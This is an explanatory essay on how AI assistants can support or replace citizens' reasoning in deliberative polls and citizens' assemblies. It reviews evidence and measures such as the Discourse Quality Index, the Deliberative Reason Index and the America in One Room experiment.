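# Designing AI assistants that support rather than replace public deliberation

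## What is public deliberation, and when does an AI assistant support or replace it?

Public deliberation is discussion in which citizens weigh reasons for and against a public choice before they form or revise a view. Much of it is informal. Organised deliberation takes place in mini-publics, which are groups of citizens picked, usually by lottery, to resemble the population and brought together to work through one question. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has collected more than 800 cases dating back to 1971 (*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, OECD, 2026).

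Software can now brief the participants in a public deliberation, divide speaking time, summarize what people said and draft the report. It can also do the reasoning that the citizens were gathered to do. These two kinds of work are harder to tell apart than they sound, and it helps to look first at deliberation without AI.

### The deliberative poll and the citizens' assembly

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, the first one took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 randomly selected Britons spent two days considering proposals for dealing with crime. Fishkin objected that ordinary polls collect impressions of headlines, because most people have little reason to study a public question closely.

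Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes a method in which organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite its members to a weekend event and send them a vetted summary of the facts and competing arguments. According to Fishkin and Luskin's *The Academic debate*, participants fill in a second questionnaire when they arrive. Organisers then assign them at random to small groups, each with a trained moderator who manages turns and time without arguing for a side. The groups work out questions to put to rival experts and politicians in a session with all participants, but they don't write a report. At the end, everyone answers the original survey again.

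The result is a set of before-and-after percentages. In Sofia in 2007, for example, participants discussed policy towards the Roma minority. Agreement that the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, and support for hiring more Roma police officers rose from 32% to 56%. But agreement that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease also rose, from 60% to 69%. Participants did not have to reconcile these answers because they did not have to sign a joint statement. Stanford University treats such shifts as the conclusions the wider public would reach if it had the same chance to learn. That interpretation depends on the evidence that deliberation improves judgment.

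A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people to study an issue and write recommendations for the government. British Columbia held the first in 2004 to design a new electoral system, rather than leave the job to politicians with party loyalties. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in the OECD's 2020 survey of the field, describes the usual process. Organisers often recruit through a "civic lottery", in which they post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to random households, then draw again among those who accept, balancing the group by demographic traits. Members first learn from experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue, and they can ask for more witnesses if they think something is missing. Then they discuss options and trade-offs with trained facilitators and write recommendations together. All members vote on the final set,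 most often by majority, and a minority report often records the views that lost. The government then responds to the report. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 100 members and considered five issues, including abortion. Based on its advice, the government called a referendum on the constitution's abortion clause.

According to Česnulaitytė, the average deliberative poll involves 226 people and lasts 1.6 days, while the average assembly involves 90 people and meets for 18.8 days over about eleven months. The assembly averages are based on only six cases, and organisers also use the name for smaller and shorter events. The Deschutes Civic Assembly on Youth Homelessness, held in Oregon in 2024, had 30 members and lasted two weekends.

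A deliberative poll measures what a cross-section of the public thinks after studying an issue, while an assembly gives its members' collective advice. An AI that drafts common positions would therefore be central to an assembly's work but have almost no use in a poll.

### AI assistants and their political use

An AI assistant is a conversational system that runs on a large language model. Developers train the model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. A person types or speaks in ordinary language, gets a fluent answer, and can ask a follow-up or object. General-purpose products such as ChatGPT will discuss nearly anything. An organiser can also configure an assistant for a single event, for instance by telling it to answer only from a vetted briefing.

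What such a system should do has become a practical question because deliberation takes so much staff time. Participants usually talk in groups of six to eight, each with a facilitator. Staff also have to read what the public sends in, and the OECD reports that a British government consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that language models turn the cost of one more participant into a computing cost, and that the price of a given quality of computation has been falling roughly tenfold a year. Weinberg (2026) goes further in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, and says that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist and the remaining obstacles are political and bureaucratic.

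Many Americans already use AI. In September 2025, 59% of American adults had asked a chatbot a question in the past month, according to Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025). In March 2026, 53% of registered voters used some form of AI at least about once a week, and 32% rarely or never used it, according to Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026).

Political use is much lower. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults, found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey, found that about 56% never use chatbots to learn about politics, 24% used them to check a claim they had come across, and 63% were uncomfortable with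 AI helping them choose a candidate. caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reported a May survey by Change Research in which only 15% of respondents expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for friends, family or colleagues.

AP-NORC's percentages are small, as it says, but a tenth of American adults is more than 25 million people. By comparison, organisers have run over 150 deliberative polls in three decades, with an average of 226 participants, for a total of about 34,000 people. People will mostly use AI for political judgments on their phones, with no moderator or opponent present.

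### Who weighs the reasons, and who reaches the conclusion

An assistant supports deliberation if it leaves citizens to weigh the reasons and reach a conclusion themselves, and replaces deliberation if it does either for them.

Suppose a city is considering rent control, a legal limit on rents or how fast landlords may raise them, and convenes an assembly of 100 residents. Members hear that a cap would let current tenants stay in their homes, but that it might discourage building and repairs and leave fewer flats for newcomers to rent. Evidence can help them assess all of these claims, but it can't settle how much a pensioner's secure tenancy should count against a young couple's search for a first flat. Weighing means deciding how much each should count, and the conclusion is the further step of saying what the city should do.

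An assistant can take over either the weighing of considerations or the conclusion while people still do the other. A member who asks an assistant which consideration matters most, and votes accordingly, still reaches a conclusion but has let the assistant do the weighing. If members argue for two weekends and a program then generates their recommendations from the transcript, the members have done the weighing but the program has drawn the conclusion.

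Looking at who cast the votes doesn't help much either, because the tally would look like any other even if all 100 members had privately asked the same assistant how to vote.

### Seven roles in the rent-control assembly

An assistant could take on at least seven roles in this assembly.

| Role | What the assistant does | Who weighs | Who concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Explains how rent caps have worked elsewhere | Members | Members |
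| Questioning | Asks a member what a cap would mean for people still looking for a flat | Members | Members |
| Moderating | Shares out speaking time | Members | Members |
| Summarising | Condenses 3,000 public comments into two pages | Partly the assistant | Members |
| Drafting | Writes the recommendation that goes to a vote | Depends on what members did beforehand | Members, if they can really refuse it |
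| Representing | Speaks for tenants who could not attend | The assistant, once it answers a new argument | Unclear |
| Deciding | Sets the cap | The assistant | The assistant |

Only deciding is always easy to classify. A member who asks an assistant for information, such as "what happened to rents in cities with a cap?", may follow with "so is it a good idea?", which invites the assistant to do the weighing. Even the factual answer involves choosing which effects to mention. People who write briefing materials also make such choices, but they do so once, in a document that both landlords and tenants can inspect, whereas nobody vets an assistant's thousands of private answers. Weinberg adds that if an assistant tailors background material to each person, people in the same discussion may work from different sets of facts.

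Questioning has a similar weakness. When an assistant asks a member to explain the reasons for a view, the member still does the reasoning. But if the assistant asks several questions that are all about landlords' losses, it is in effect arguing for one side.

Some of a moderator's work is mechanical, but some of it affects the substance of the discussion. When Chile's Senate brought 514 people together online for three days in 2021, an automated facilitator called Alice shared out speaking time and encouraged quiet participants to join in. In the chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, the OECD says that a human facilitator should neither supply content nor direct the outcome. But it also counts helping a group find common ground as part of the job, which is much closer to the substance than keeping time. Ruling a remark off topic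 is too, because software that cuts off a member for bringing up wages in a session about rents has ruled out wages as a relevant reason.

Summarising is harder still, because it requires deciding which comments make the same point. Weinberg imagines 10,000 submissions on a transit plan, 200 of which raise its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and a tool that puts those 200 under a general heading about community impact or drops them. In the rent-control case, a heading such as "concerns about landlords" might group investors who oppose any cap with widows who let out one room and want only an exemption. The members still draw the conclusions, but from reasons that someone else has already sorted by how many comments gave them. Human note-takers do this too, but at the scale of 3,000 comments in one afternoon, nobody is likely to check the sorting.

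On drafting, Enríquez and colleagues welcome AI that finds consensus among positions people have already stated, but think AI that generates consensus statements risks substituting for deliberation. The distinction is useful, but what members do before and after the text appears probably matters more than whether AI generated it. If a generated draft follows from members' own arguments and they then pick it apart clause by clause, they still do the weighing and reach the conclusion themselves. That may not be true if everyone approves a sentence a resident wrote because an algorithm put it at the top of the page. Some of the safeguards that Enríquez and colleagues propose elsewhere in the paper support this view: offering several options instead of one recommendation, having people validate whatever the AI produces, and making its help optional.

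An assistant can represent someone by relaying their words or by answering for them. If it reads out a statement from a tenant who works night shifts, it is relaying the tenant's words. But suppose another member replies that a rent cap would stop the landlord fixing the boiler. If the assistant answers on the tenant's behalf, it is guessing how the tenant would weigh an argument they have never heard. Even if the guess is right, the tenant has not deliberated.

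### Four principles for assistance

Enríquez and colleagues, at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offer four principles for such systems. Agency means that AI should inform and enable people's choices without making them. This rules out distorting the information people need, secretly narrowing their options, and pressing them towards a conclusion. Mutual respect means helping opponents talk civilly, for example by flagging an offensive phrase and suggesting another, without suppressing the disagreement. Equality means access across languages, literacy and expertise, and protection against any person, bot or elite group dominating the discussion. The last principle, augmenting active citizenship, means that AI may help people find information, express their position and understand others, but may not take over the responsibilities that make someone a citizen.

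Agency and augmentation largely overlap with the tests of who weighs the arguments and who draws the conclusions. Respect and equality add something those tests miss, because an assistant could leave every judgment to the assembly's members and still serve fluent English speakers better than everyone else.

The paper argues that rival lists permit too much. A manipulative system could be fully transparent about its methods and still be manipulative. User satisfaction is a worse guide, because people may prefer validation to challenge. Efficiency is the most tempting rival, but the paper limits where it should apply: "AI should reduce friction in accessing information, not in deliberative processing itself." It argues that people need time to understand other views and revise their own, and that a process that cuts out this time also loses the changes of mind that give deliberation its value.

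This rule works well for the easy cases. Putting the city's housing code into plain language removes friction in access, while telling a member which side has the better argument removes friction in thinking. The two-page summary of 3,000 comments removes both, because it makes the comments accessible but also spares members from hearing their neighbours out, which is a large part of what they came to do. Enríquez and colleagues favour such summaries but warn that language models tend to underrepresent minority views in them. They also say that their position is normative and that the evidence so far shows components working in carefully designed settings.

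### What governments use AI for

For its 2026 report, co-financed by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, the OECD gathered 50 cases of AI in citizen participation from 22 countries and sorted them into nine types of application. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a Bertelsmann Stiftung policy brief from July, gives the counts. Fifteen cases were "sense-making", which is software that clusters and summarises what citizens write. Nine were virtual assistants, mostly chatbots that guide people through information and procedures, and eight were translation. The other six types, which include running live discussions and filtering out abuse, had two to four cases each. The OECD found its cases through desk research and says that they do not generalise, so the counts are only a rough guide to what is common. Most of the adoption it saw was ad hoc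 or in pilots.

The most common use, at 15 of 50, is summarising, which is also one of the hardest roles to classify. Summarising with AI can save time. Cambridge, in England, cut the time it spent processing residents' comments on design guidelines for its northern neighbourhoods by about half. When the British government tested its own tool, Consult, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, it identified themes well and sped up the review. However, it had difficulty detecting which themes were missing, and the analysts wanted more control over some of the steps.

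Many of these are consultations, in which people send in views and never meet. Deliberative events are fewer, and AI has mostly had a background role in them. At the Deschutes assembly, for example, a platform transcribed and organised the discussions for the facilitators, while the 30 members produced 23 recommendations, each with more than 77% approval. None of the nine types involves AI making decisions. AI agents that represent citizens are only a prospect. Citizens would own these agents and configure them to voice opinions they had selected in advance, but the OECD found that the use of AI agents of any kind in participation remains very limited.

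## Does deliberation improve judgment, and how is that measured?

Suppose 60 of the 100 members of an assembly on rent control favour a cap when they arrive, and only 40 do when they leave. An economist who thinks caps discourage building will say their judgment improved, and a tenants' union will say it got worse, because each is comparing the members' views with its own. Comparing views with a known answer works for a factual question, such as how many flats the city added last year, but there is no known answer to how much weight a pensioner's interest in keeping a flat should have against a young couple's interest in finding one.

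A useful test of judgment is therefore one the economist and the union could both accept before knowing the result. Researchers have tried at least five such tests. They check whether participants know more afterwards, whether participants' opinions change more than those of people who stayed at home, whether opposing parties end up closer together, how well people argue, and whether people's conclusions fit their reasons.

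### Knowledge, opinion change and partisan distance

Knowledge is the easiest part of judgment to test, because organisers can set the same factual quiz before and after deliberation. A participant who has learned the city's vacancy rate can better judge a rent cap, but may still ignore that rate when voting. Whoever writes the quiz also chooses which facts count as knowledge. A quiz with ten questions about building costs and none about evictions would make participants who listened to the landlords look well informed.

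Measuring how deliberation changes opinions requires a control group of similar people who answer the same surveys but don't take part. If a scandal about a landlord breaks between the two surveys, it will shift opinions in both groups, so only the difference between them can be due to the deliberation. That difference shows that deliberating changed minds, but not that it did so for good reasons. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Deliberation Happens* that a group that talks itself into a more extreme position has also changed its opinion. Measuring opinion change also misses people who think hard about the other side's case but keep their original view.

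Partisan distance is an unreliable measure of whether deliberation improves judgment, though it is attractive in a country as divided as the United States. Two parties can converge because the same misleading briefing persuaded both, or because one side got tired of arguing. They can also understand each other well and find that they disagree more than they thought.

### America in One Room

The best-known test of this is America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on the poll. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a sample of registered voters from across the United States, 523 of whom completed the event. It also recruited 844 controls, who answered essentially the same questionnaires but received no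 briefing and joined no discussion.

The participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Before and after the event, they rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of one party started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of the other party started at the opposite end. Most members of each party who had an opinion also leaned towards their own party's end.

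Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26. On 20, the change was statistically significant compared with the control group, which hardly moved. Some of the shifts in support were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
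| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The count of 20 generously includes the trade agreement. Support for it rose among Democrats too, so the gap between the parties did not shrink significantly, but Fishkin and colleagues count it because both parties ended up in favour. On a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap widened slightly.

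Deliberators who began at 0 or 10 moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. Some of this was bound to happen, since a person at 10 can only go down. But on every proposal they moved significantly more than controls who also began at 0 or 10.

Participants also rated each party on a "thermometer" from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings stayed about the same. Ratings rose most among people who had started with the most extreme positions. The ten Republicans who chose an endpoint of the scale on 16 or more of the polarised proposals went from 5 to 29. But the parties' ratings of each other were still low, and they remained far apart on most of the polarised proposals.

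### What lasted and what faded

NORC surveyed both groups again in July 2020, just before the presidential election that autumn, and in the weeks after it. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into one score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend in Dallas, the deliberators had moved left on four of the five issue areas and right on the economy. Ten months later, they had moved most of the way back and no longer differed from the control group.

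Fishkin and colleagues argue that participants' return to roughly their earlier opinions does not undermine a deliberative poll as a way of consulting the public, because a government that asks for advice wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. That's reasonable if the government acts soon, but less reassuring for anyone who hopes that deliberation will make better voters, since participants will vote with roughly the opinions they had before.

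The deliberators' engagement with politics lasted longer. In 2020 they followed the campaign more closely than the controls and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This last difference was absent at the end of the weekend, so they must have learned this afterwards. Fishkin and colleagues call the combination a civic awakening and find that it made people more likely to vote.

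The effect on vote choice is harder to explain. In October 2020, the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, and the deliberators favoured Biden by 28.2. Dropouts do not account for the gap, because the make-up of the two groups had not diverged since 2019. According to Fishkin and colleagues, the leftward shift over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about two percentage points, and by about six among people who started near the middle. A 24-point difference in the margin means that about 12 in every 100 people chose differently, so the leftward shift leaves most of the difference unexplained.

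People's policy views predicted their votes more strongly among the deliberators than among the controls. This can count as better judgment, because Biden and Trump supporters could both agree that it's better for people to vote in line with what they believe. A swing towards one candidate can't count as better judgment, for the same reason that a swing against rent control can't.

### The Discourse Quality Index

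Researchers code transcripts to study what happened during a discussion, which surveys don't record. They most often use the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which the political scientist Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that people should settle public questions by exchanging reasons as equals. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, a master's thesis (Flechtner, 2025), lists the DQI's five dimensions: participation, the level of justification, the content of the justification, respect, and constructive politics.

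In the rent-control assembly, a speaker who said "cap the rents, landlords are crooks" would score badly. A speaker would get a high score for saying "A cap would protect tenants who can't move, though I accept that it may slow building, so perhaps we should exempt new flats", because he or she gives a reason that concerns other people, takes the opposing argument seriously and offers a compromise.

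A good contribution to a discussion need not reflect good thinking. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list the quality of the argument itself and the speaker's sincerity among the DQI's blind spots. A landlord who cares only about income can score well by speaking courteously about the common good, while a quiet member who listens for two weekends and changes their mind leaves almost no trace in the transcript. As Niemeyer and colleagues note, the DQI also adds up individual scores, so it can miss whether the group as a whole took account of everything relevant. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) applies a similar objection to language models, which write polite, well-justified text whether or not there is any reasoning behind it.

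### The Deliberative Reason Index

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how people's conclusions relate to their reasons, not what they say during discussion. The political scientists Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri set it out in their chapter *Deliberative reason index* (2022). It is based on meta-consensus, which is agreement about what a decision depends on, without agreement on the decision itself. In the three kinds Flechtner describes, people accept each other's values as legitimate, accept each other's factual beliefs as credible, or agree on which options are worth considering. A tenant and a landlord may never agree on a rent cap, but they can agree that their dispute is about tenants' security versus housing supply, and that someone who cares more about security would reasonably want the cap.

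If a group has this kind of understanding, then people who see the considerations alike should want similar policies, and people who see them differently should want different ones. The DRI measures how far that holds:

1. Each participant privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, from "most agree" to "most disagree", and ranks a handful of policy options.
2. For each pair of participants, the researcher correlates their ratings of the statements. The result is 1 if the two people order them identically, 0 if their answers are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
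3. The researcher does the same with the pair's rankings of the options.
4. The difference between the two correlations, ignoring its sign, is the pair's gap.
5. The researcher averages the gaps over all pairs, doubles the average and subtracts it from 1.

The DRI is 1 minus twice the average gap. For example, three members of the rent-control assembly are a tenant, someone looking for a flat, and a landlord.

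| Pair | Considerations, before | Preferences, before | Gap | Considerations, after | Preferences, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant and flat-hunter | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tenant and landlord | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.15 |
| Flat-hunter and landlord | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

Before the discussion, the average gap is 0.4 and the DRI is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Afterwards the average gap is 0.2 and the DRI is 0.6. Half of the improvement comes from the tenant and the flat-hunter, who saw the issue in much the same way all along but at first wanted quite different policies. The tenant and the landlord still disagree about nearly everything, but this doesn't lower the score much because their disagreement about policy now matches their disagreement about the issue.

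Flechtner gives this formula with a range of −1 to 1, but scores can fall below −1. Two correlations can differ by as much as 2, and any average gap above 1 takes the score below −1. Suppose three members rate every statement identically but rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each pair's considerations correlate at 1 and their preferences at −0.5, so every gap is 1.5 and the DRI is −2. In a group of two, the gap could reach 2, which would give a DRI of −3.

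Niemeyer and colleagues describe the same measure geometrically, plotting each pair as a point with agreement on considerations along one axis and agreement on preferences along the other. They then measure the point's distance from the diagonal where the two are equal, which is the gap divided by √2. In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, Veri (2026) writes the score as (λ − 2D)/λ, where D is the average distance and λ is a scaling constant. If λ is √2/2, this is exactly Flechtner's formula. If λ is √2, the largest possible distance, the score is 1 minus the average gap, which matches the stated range of −1 to 1. But people answering at random would then typically score above 0.5, whereas Niemeyer and colleagues say that a random-looking pattern scores near 0. So Flechtner's formula is probably right and the stated range wrong. The discrepancy rarely matters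 in practice, because most real groups score between 0 and 1.

Chance matters more. With 30 statements and five options, people answering at random would have an average gap of a little over 0.4, which gives a DRI of slightly more than 0.1. With ten options, chance alone gives nearly 0.4, because correlations over longer lists stay closer to zero and therefore closer to each other. The 0.2 in the example above is not much better than guessing. Veri found that random answers scored 0.39 in simulated groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100. Those simulations correlate statements with options across a whole group instead of comparing one person with another, so the effect of group size may not apply to the usual version. Veri proposes discounting pairs of correlations that are both close to zero, but the correction as printed would raise their scores instead of lowering them. The software package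 *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026) provides a more direct check by testing how often chance would produce a DRI as high as the group's.

### What the DRI has found

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums, all in Western countries. One was a citizens' jury of 12 people in Far North Queensland, who had to decide what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. They could pave it, upgrade it to an ordinary dirt road, stabilise the worst spots, leave it alone or close it. Before deliberating, the jurors agreed fairly well about the considerations but not about the road, and their DRI was −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this to misleading claims made by both environmental and development interests in the public debate. After deliberating, the jurors' preferences had become consistent with the considerations they already shared, and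 their DRI was 0.49.

The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums. The average gain from taking part was about 0.11, and gains were larger where organisers had first helped participants work as a group. Veri reports scores for five Swiss cases. Four rose by between 0.10 and 0.33, but the score for the case on health costs rose only from 0.26 to 0.27.

This evidence is good but limited. The analysis includes only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated in the 19 forums. The 39 controls in total did not improve their DRI, which suggests that filling in the survey twice isn't enough to raise it, but the group is too small to rule out much else.

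The index also has limits. It is symmetric, so it can't distinguish a person who changed their preferred policy to fit their reasons from one who adjusted their reasons to justify a policy they already wanted. It can't detect a consideration that the researchers left off the list. And if an expert persuaded everyone of the same mistaken account of how housing markets work, their answers might still fit together very well. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility, but think it unlikely where participants hear advocates from several sides, and found no sign of it in their cases.

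### The sceptics' case

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make groups more extreme, which he calls the law of group polarisation. Fishkin and colleagues describe two causes. If most people in a group lean one way, most of the arguments they hear will favour that side. People also compare themselves with the others and shift their views to fit in.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie's *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) describes an experiment on deliberation with 63 people from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples with people from their own city. On all three issues, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became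 more alike.

The Colorado experiment is sound evidence about what happens when like-minded people talk, as they do in most political conversation. But its groups lacked the features that a deliberative poll uses to prevent polarisation. In the Dallas poll, organisers assigned people to groups at random, gave them arguments for both sides, had moderators raise any the group missed, and collected final opinions in confidential questionnaires, with no show of hands.

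In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn studied small groups in 21 deliberative polls. For every group on every issue, 2,601 combinations in all, they measured whether members' opinions became more alike, whether the group's average moved towards the nearer extreme, and whether that average moved towards the views of the socially advantaged members. None of these happened routinely or strongly. Opinions became very slightly more alike. If anything, groups became more moderate and moved away from the views of the advantaged members.

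Fishkin invented the deliberative poll, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but polarisation would be hard to overlook across 2,601 combinations. The study is weaker evidence about citizens' assemblies, because their members have to write recommendations together and vote on them. Niemeyer and colleagues note that towards the end of British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, members came under pressure to join a consensus so that their proposal would do better in the referendum.

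Advantaged participants can also dominate the discussion itself, not only the opinions people end up with. In Europolis, a deliberative poll held across Europe, the least privileged participants scored lowest for skill in arguing on the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). The most sophisticated speakers listened to them respectfully and seemed just as open-minded. In the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, education, gender and age had little bearing on scores on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). The better educated therefore probably have an advantage in the discussion, but there is little sign that they use it to pull everyone else towards their own conclusions.

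Self-selection is the objection with the weakest answer. Invitations go out by lottery, but people choose whether to spend a weekend deliberating with strangers. The America in One Room participants resembled the controls in some relevant ways. Fishkin and colleagues found no significant difference on five of seven questions of general political knowledge, and almost no difference in whether people thought that those who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. But the controls had also agreed to join a survey panel, so neither group represents people who ignore such invitations.

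People can also drop out later. In one of the 19 forums, the firmest climate sceptics left once they realised they would not get their way, and the group's DRI went up. Because DRI can rise when dissenters leave, it should be reported with a count of who stayed.

The evidence supports the claim that deliberation can improve judgment under certain conditions. Talk among like-minded people tends to make them more extreme, and the findings from Dallas and Queensland don't contradict that. But when people with different views meet with balanced information and a moderator, and give their final opinions privately, opposing partisans usually move closer, and in most of the forums that researchers have scored, people's conclusions come to fit their reasons better. The new opinions can fade within ten months, while the interest in politics lasts longer. All of these findings come from people who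 accepted an invitation to deliberate, whereas most people who ask an AI assistant a political question never received one.

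## Which parts of a deliberative event do the work?

Participants in America in One Room got a briefing, moderated discussion and experts to question in one weekend. Comparing them with the control group shows what the whole weekend did, but can't show whether the same people would have changed their minds after reading the briefing at home.

An assistant that explains an issue well could provide most of the benefit of a deliberative event to anyone with a phone, if most of that benefit comes from the briefing. But if it comes mostly from the other people in the room, a private conversation with software will not provide it, however good the explanations are.

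Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), call the usual deliberative poll "one, grand, undifferentiated treatment". The treatment begins before the event, because people who expect to spend a weekend on a subject may start discussing it with family and friends, and it continues in corridors and over meals. Few researchers have tried to measure the effects of its parts separately. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites two experiments that do so for deliberative polls.

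### Information before discussion

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer followed a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. Jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer credit much of this to "deliberation within", the weighing people do in their own heads. Three later juries on wind farms also changed their opinions most in the information phase.

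Goodin argued that conversation is useful mainly because it prompts private thinking. On that view, a homeowner who seriously imagines being evicted may gain as much as one who meets an evicted tenant.

But the information phase came first, when jurors had the most to learn, and any phase held first might have changed the most minds. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* that the jury had no control group. And jurors who study an issue knowing they will soon have to discuss it are in a different position from someone reading alone.

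### The New Haven experiment

Farrar and colleagues avoided the problem of order by building an experiment into a deliberative poll held in New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. They interviewed 1,032 people from the area, and 133 came. The participants discussed two local issues: the future of passenger flights at the regional airport, and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. Organisers split them at random into 16 small groups. On Saturday morning, eight discussed the airport and eight discussed revenue sharing. Everyone then answered the survey, and the groups switched issues in the afternoon.

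By that second survey, all the participants had received the same invitation and the same briefing on both issues, and they differed only in how they had spent the morning.

| Change from first interview to second survey | Groups that had discussed the issue | Groups that had not |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards non-compulsory revenue sharing over local control (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.31 | −0.01 |
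| Shift away from expanding the airport (same scale) | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Correct answers about revenue sharing | 24% to 64% | 27% to 34% |

On revenue sharing, nearly all the change came from the session. People who had the briefing but hadn't yet discussed the issue learned little and didn't change their views. They moved by 0.32 between then and the end of the weekend, during which they discussed it on Saturday afternoon and again on Sunday. On the airport, the difference between the two halves could easily be due to chance, and neither half moved much after the second survey, so most of the change probably happened before the weekend.

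Farrar and colleagues attribute the contrast to how familiar the issues were. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. People had already heard the arguments about the airport, so the event had less to add.

The morning session also changed how people ranked the options. Suppose a city can choose no rent cap, a loose cap or a tight cap. If everyone sees these as points on one line, someone who most wants no cap will prefer a loose cap to a tight one. Preferences that all fit one line are called single-peaked. They reflect a kind of meta-consensus about how the options relate to each other, and they rule out cycles in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the groups that had discussed revenue sharing, the largest share of people whose rankings fit the same line rose from 47% to 78%, compared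 with a rise from 56% to 63% in the other groups.

Experts may account for much of the effect in both New Haven and the Australian jury, though neither study can isolate their contribution. The two results seem to conflict because, in New Haven, the briefing had little effect and the session had a large one. But each New Haven session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, and a jury's information phase usually includes expert witnesses too.

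### Thinking alone and thinking together

Minozzi and colleagues ran an experiment that comes nearer to the situation of one person with an assistant. In 2017, working with two US senators, they recruited the senators' constituents to consider immigration reform, and assigned them at random to three conditions. The analysis covers 402 people:

- 198 joined moderated text chats of two to nine people, which lasted 45 minutes to an hour.
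- 102 worked alone through the same videos and trade-offs, in a survey that made them spend a minimum time on each screen.
- 102 had access to the same material but could skip it.

The researchers then asked 41 questions covering nine outcomes, including knowledge, emotions and trust in government. Compared with people who could skip the material, those who worked through it alone scored 3.3 percentage points higher on average, and those who discussed it scored 5.8 points higher.

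Discussion mainly improved how people felt about the exercise. It raised satisfaction with the session by 10 points, compared with 4 for working alone, and enthusiasm about the issue by 9 points, compared with 3. People who had talked were also more likely to believe they had changed their minds. On the factual quiz, the solitary group gained 7 points and the discussion group 4, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither format made people less angry about immigration.

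Some of the advantage may also come from who turned up. Joining a chat at a fixed time takes more commitment than filling in a survey, and 32 people who joined a chat never completed the questions afterwards. Minozzi and colleagues reweighted the groups to make them comparable, but this can only correct for traits they measured. About 81% of the sample had a college degree.

The result for people working alone is encouraging for assistants, but these people learned more than the controls because the survey kept them on task, and an assistant's user can close the app at any moment. In New Haven, where nobody checked whether participants had read the briefing, having it made little difference to their views on revenue sharing. But unlike a survey, an assistant can challenge a weak reason and wait for a better one, which is part of what a group does. An assistant might therefore achieve more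 or less than the 3.3 points.

### Five explanations for Europolis

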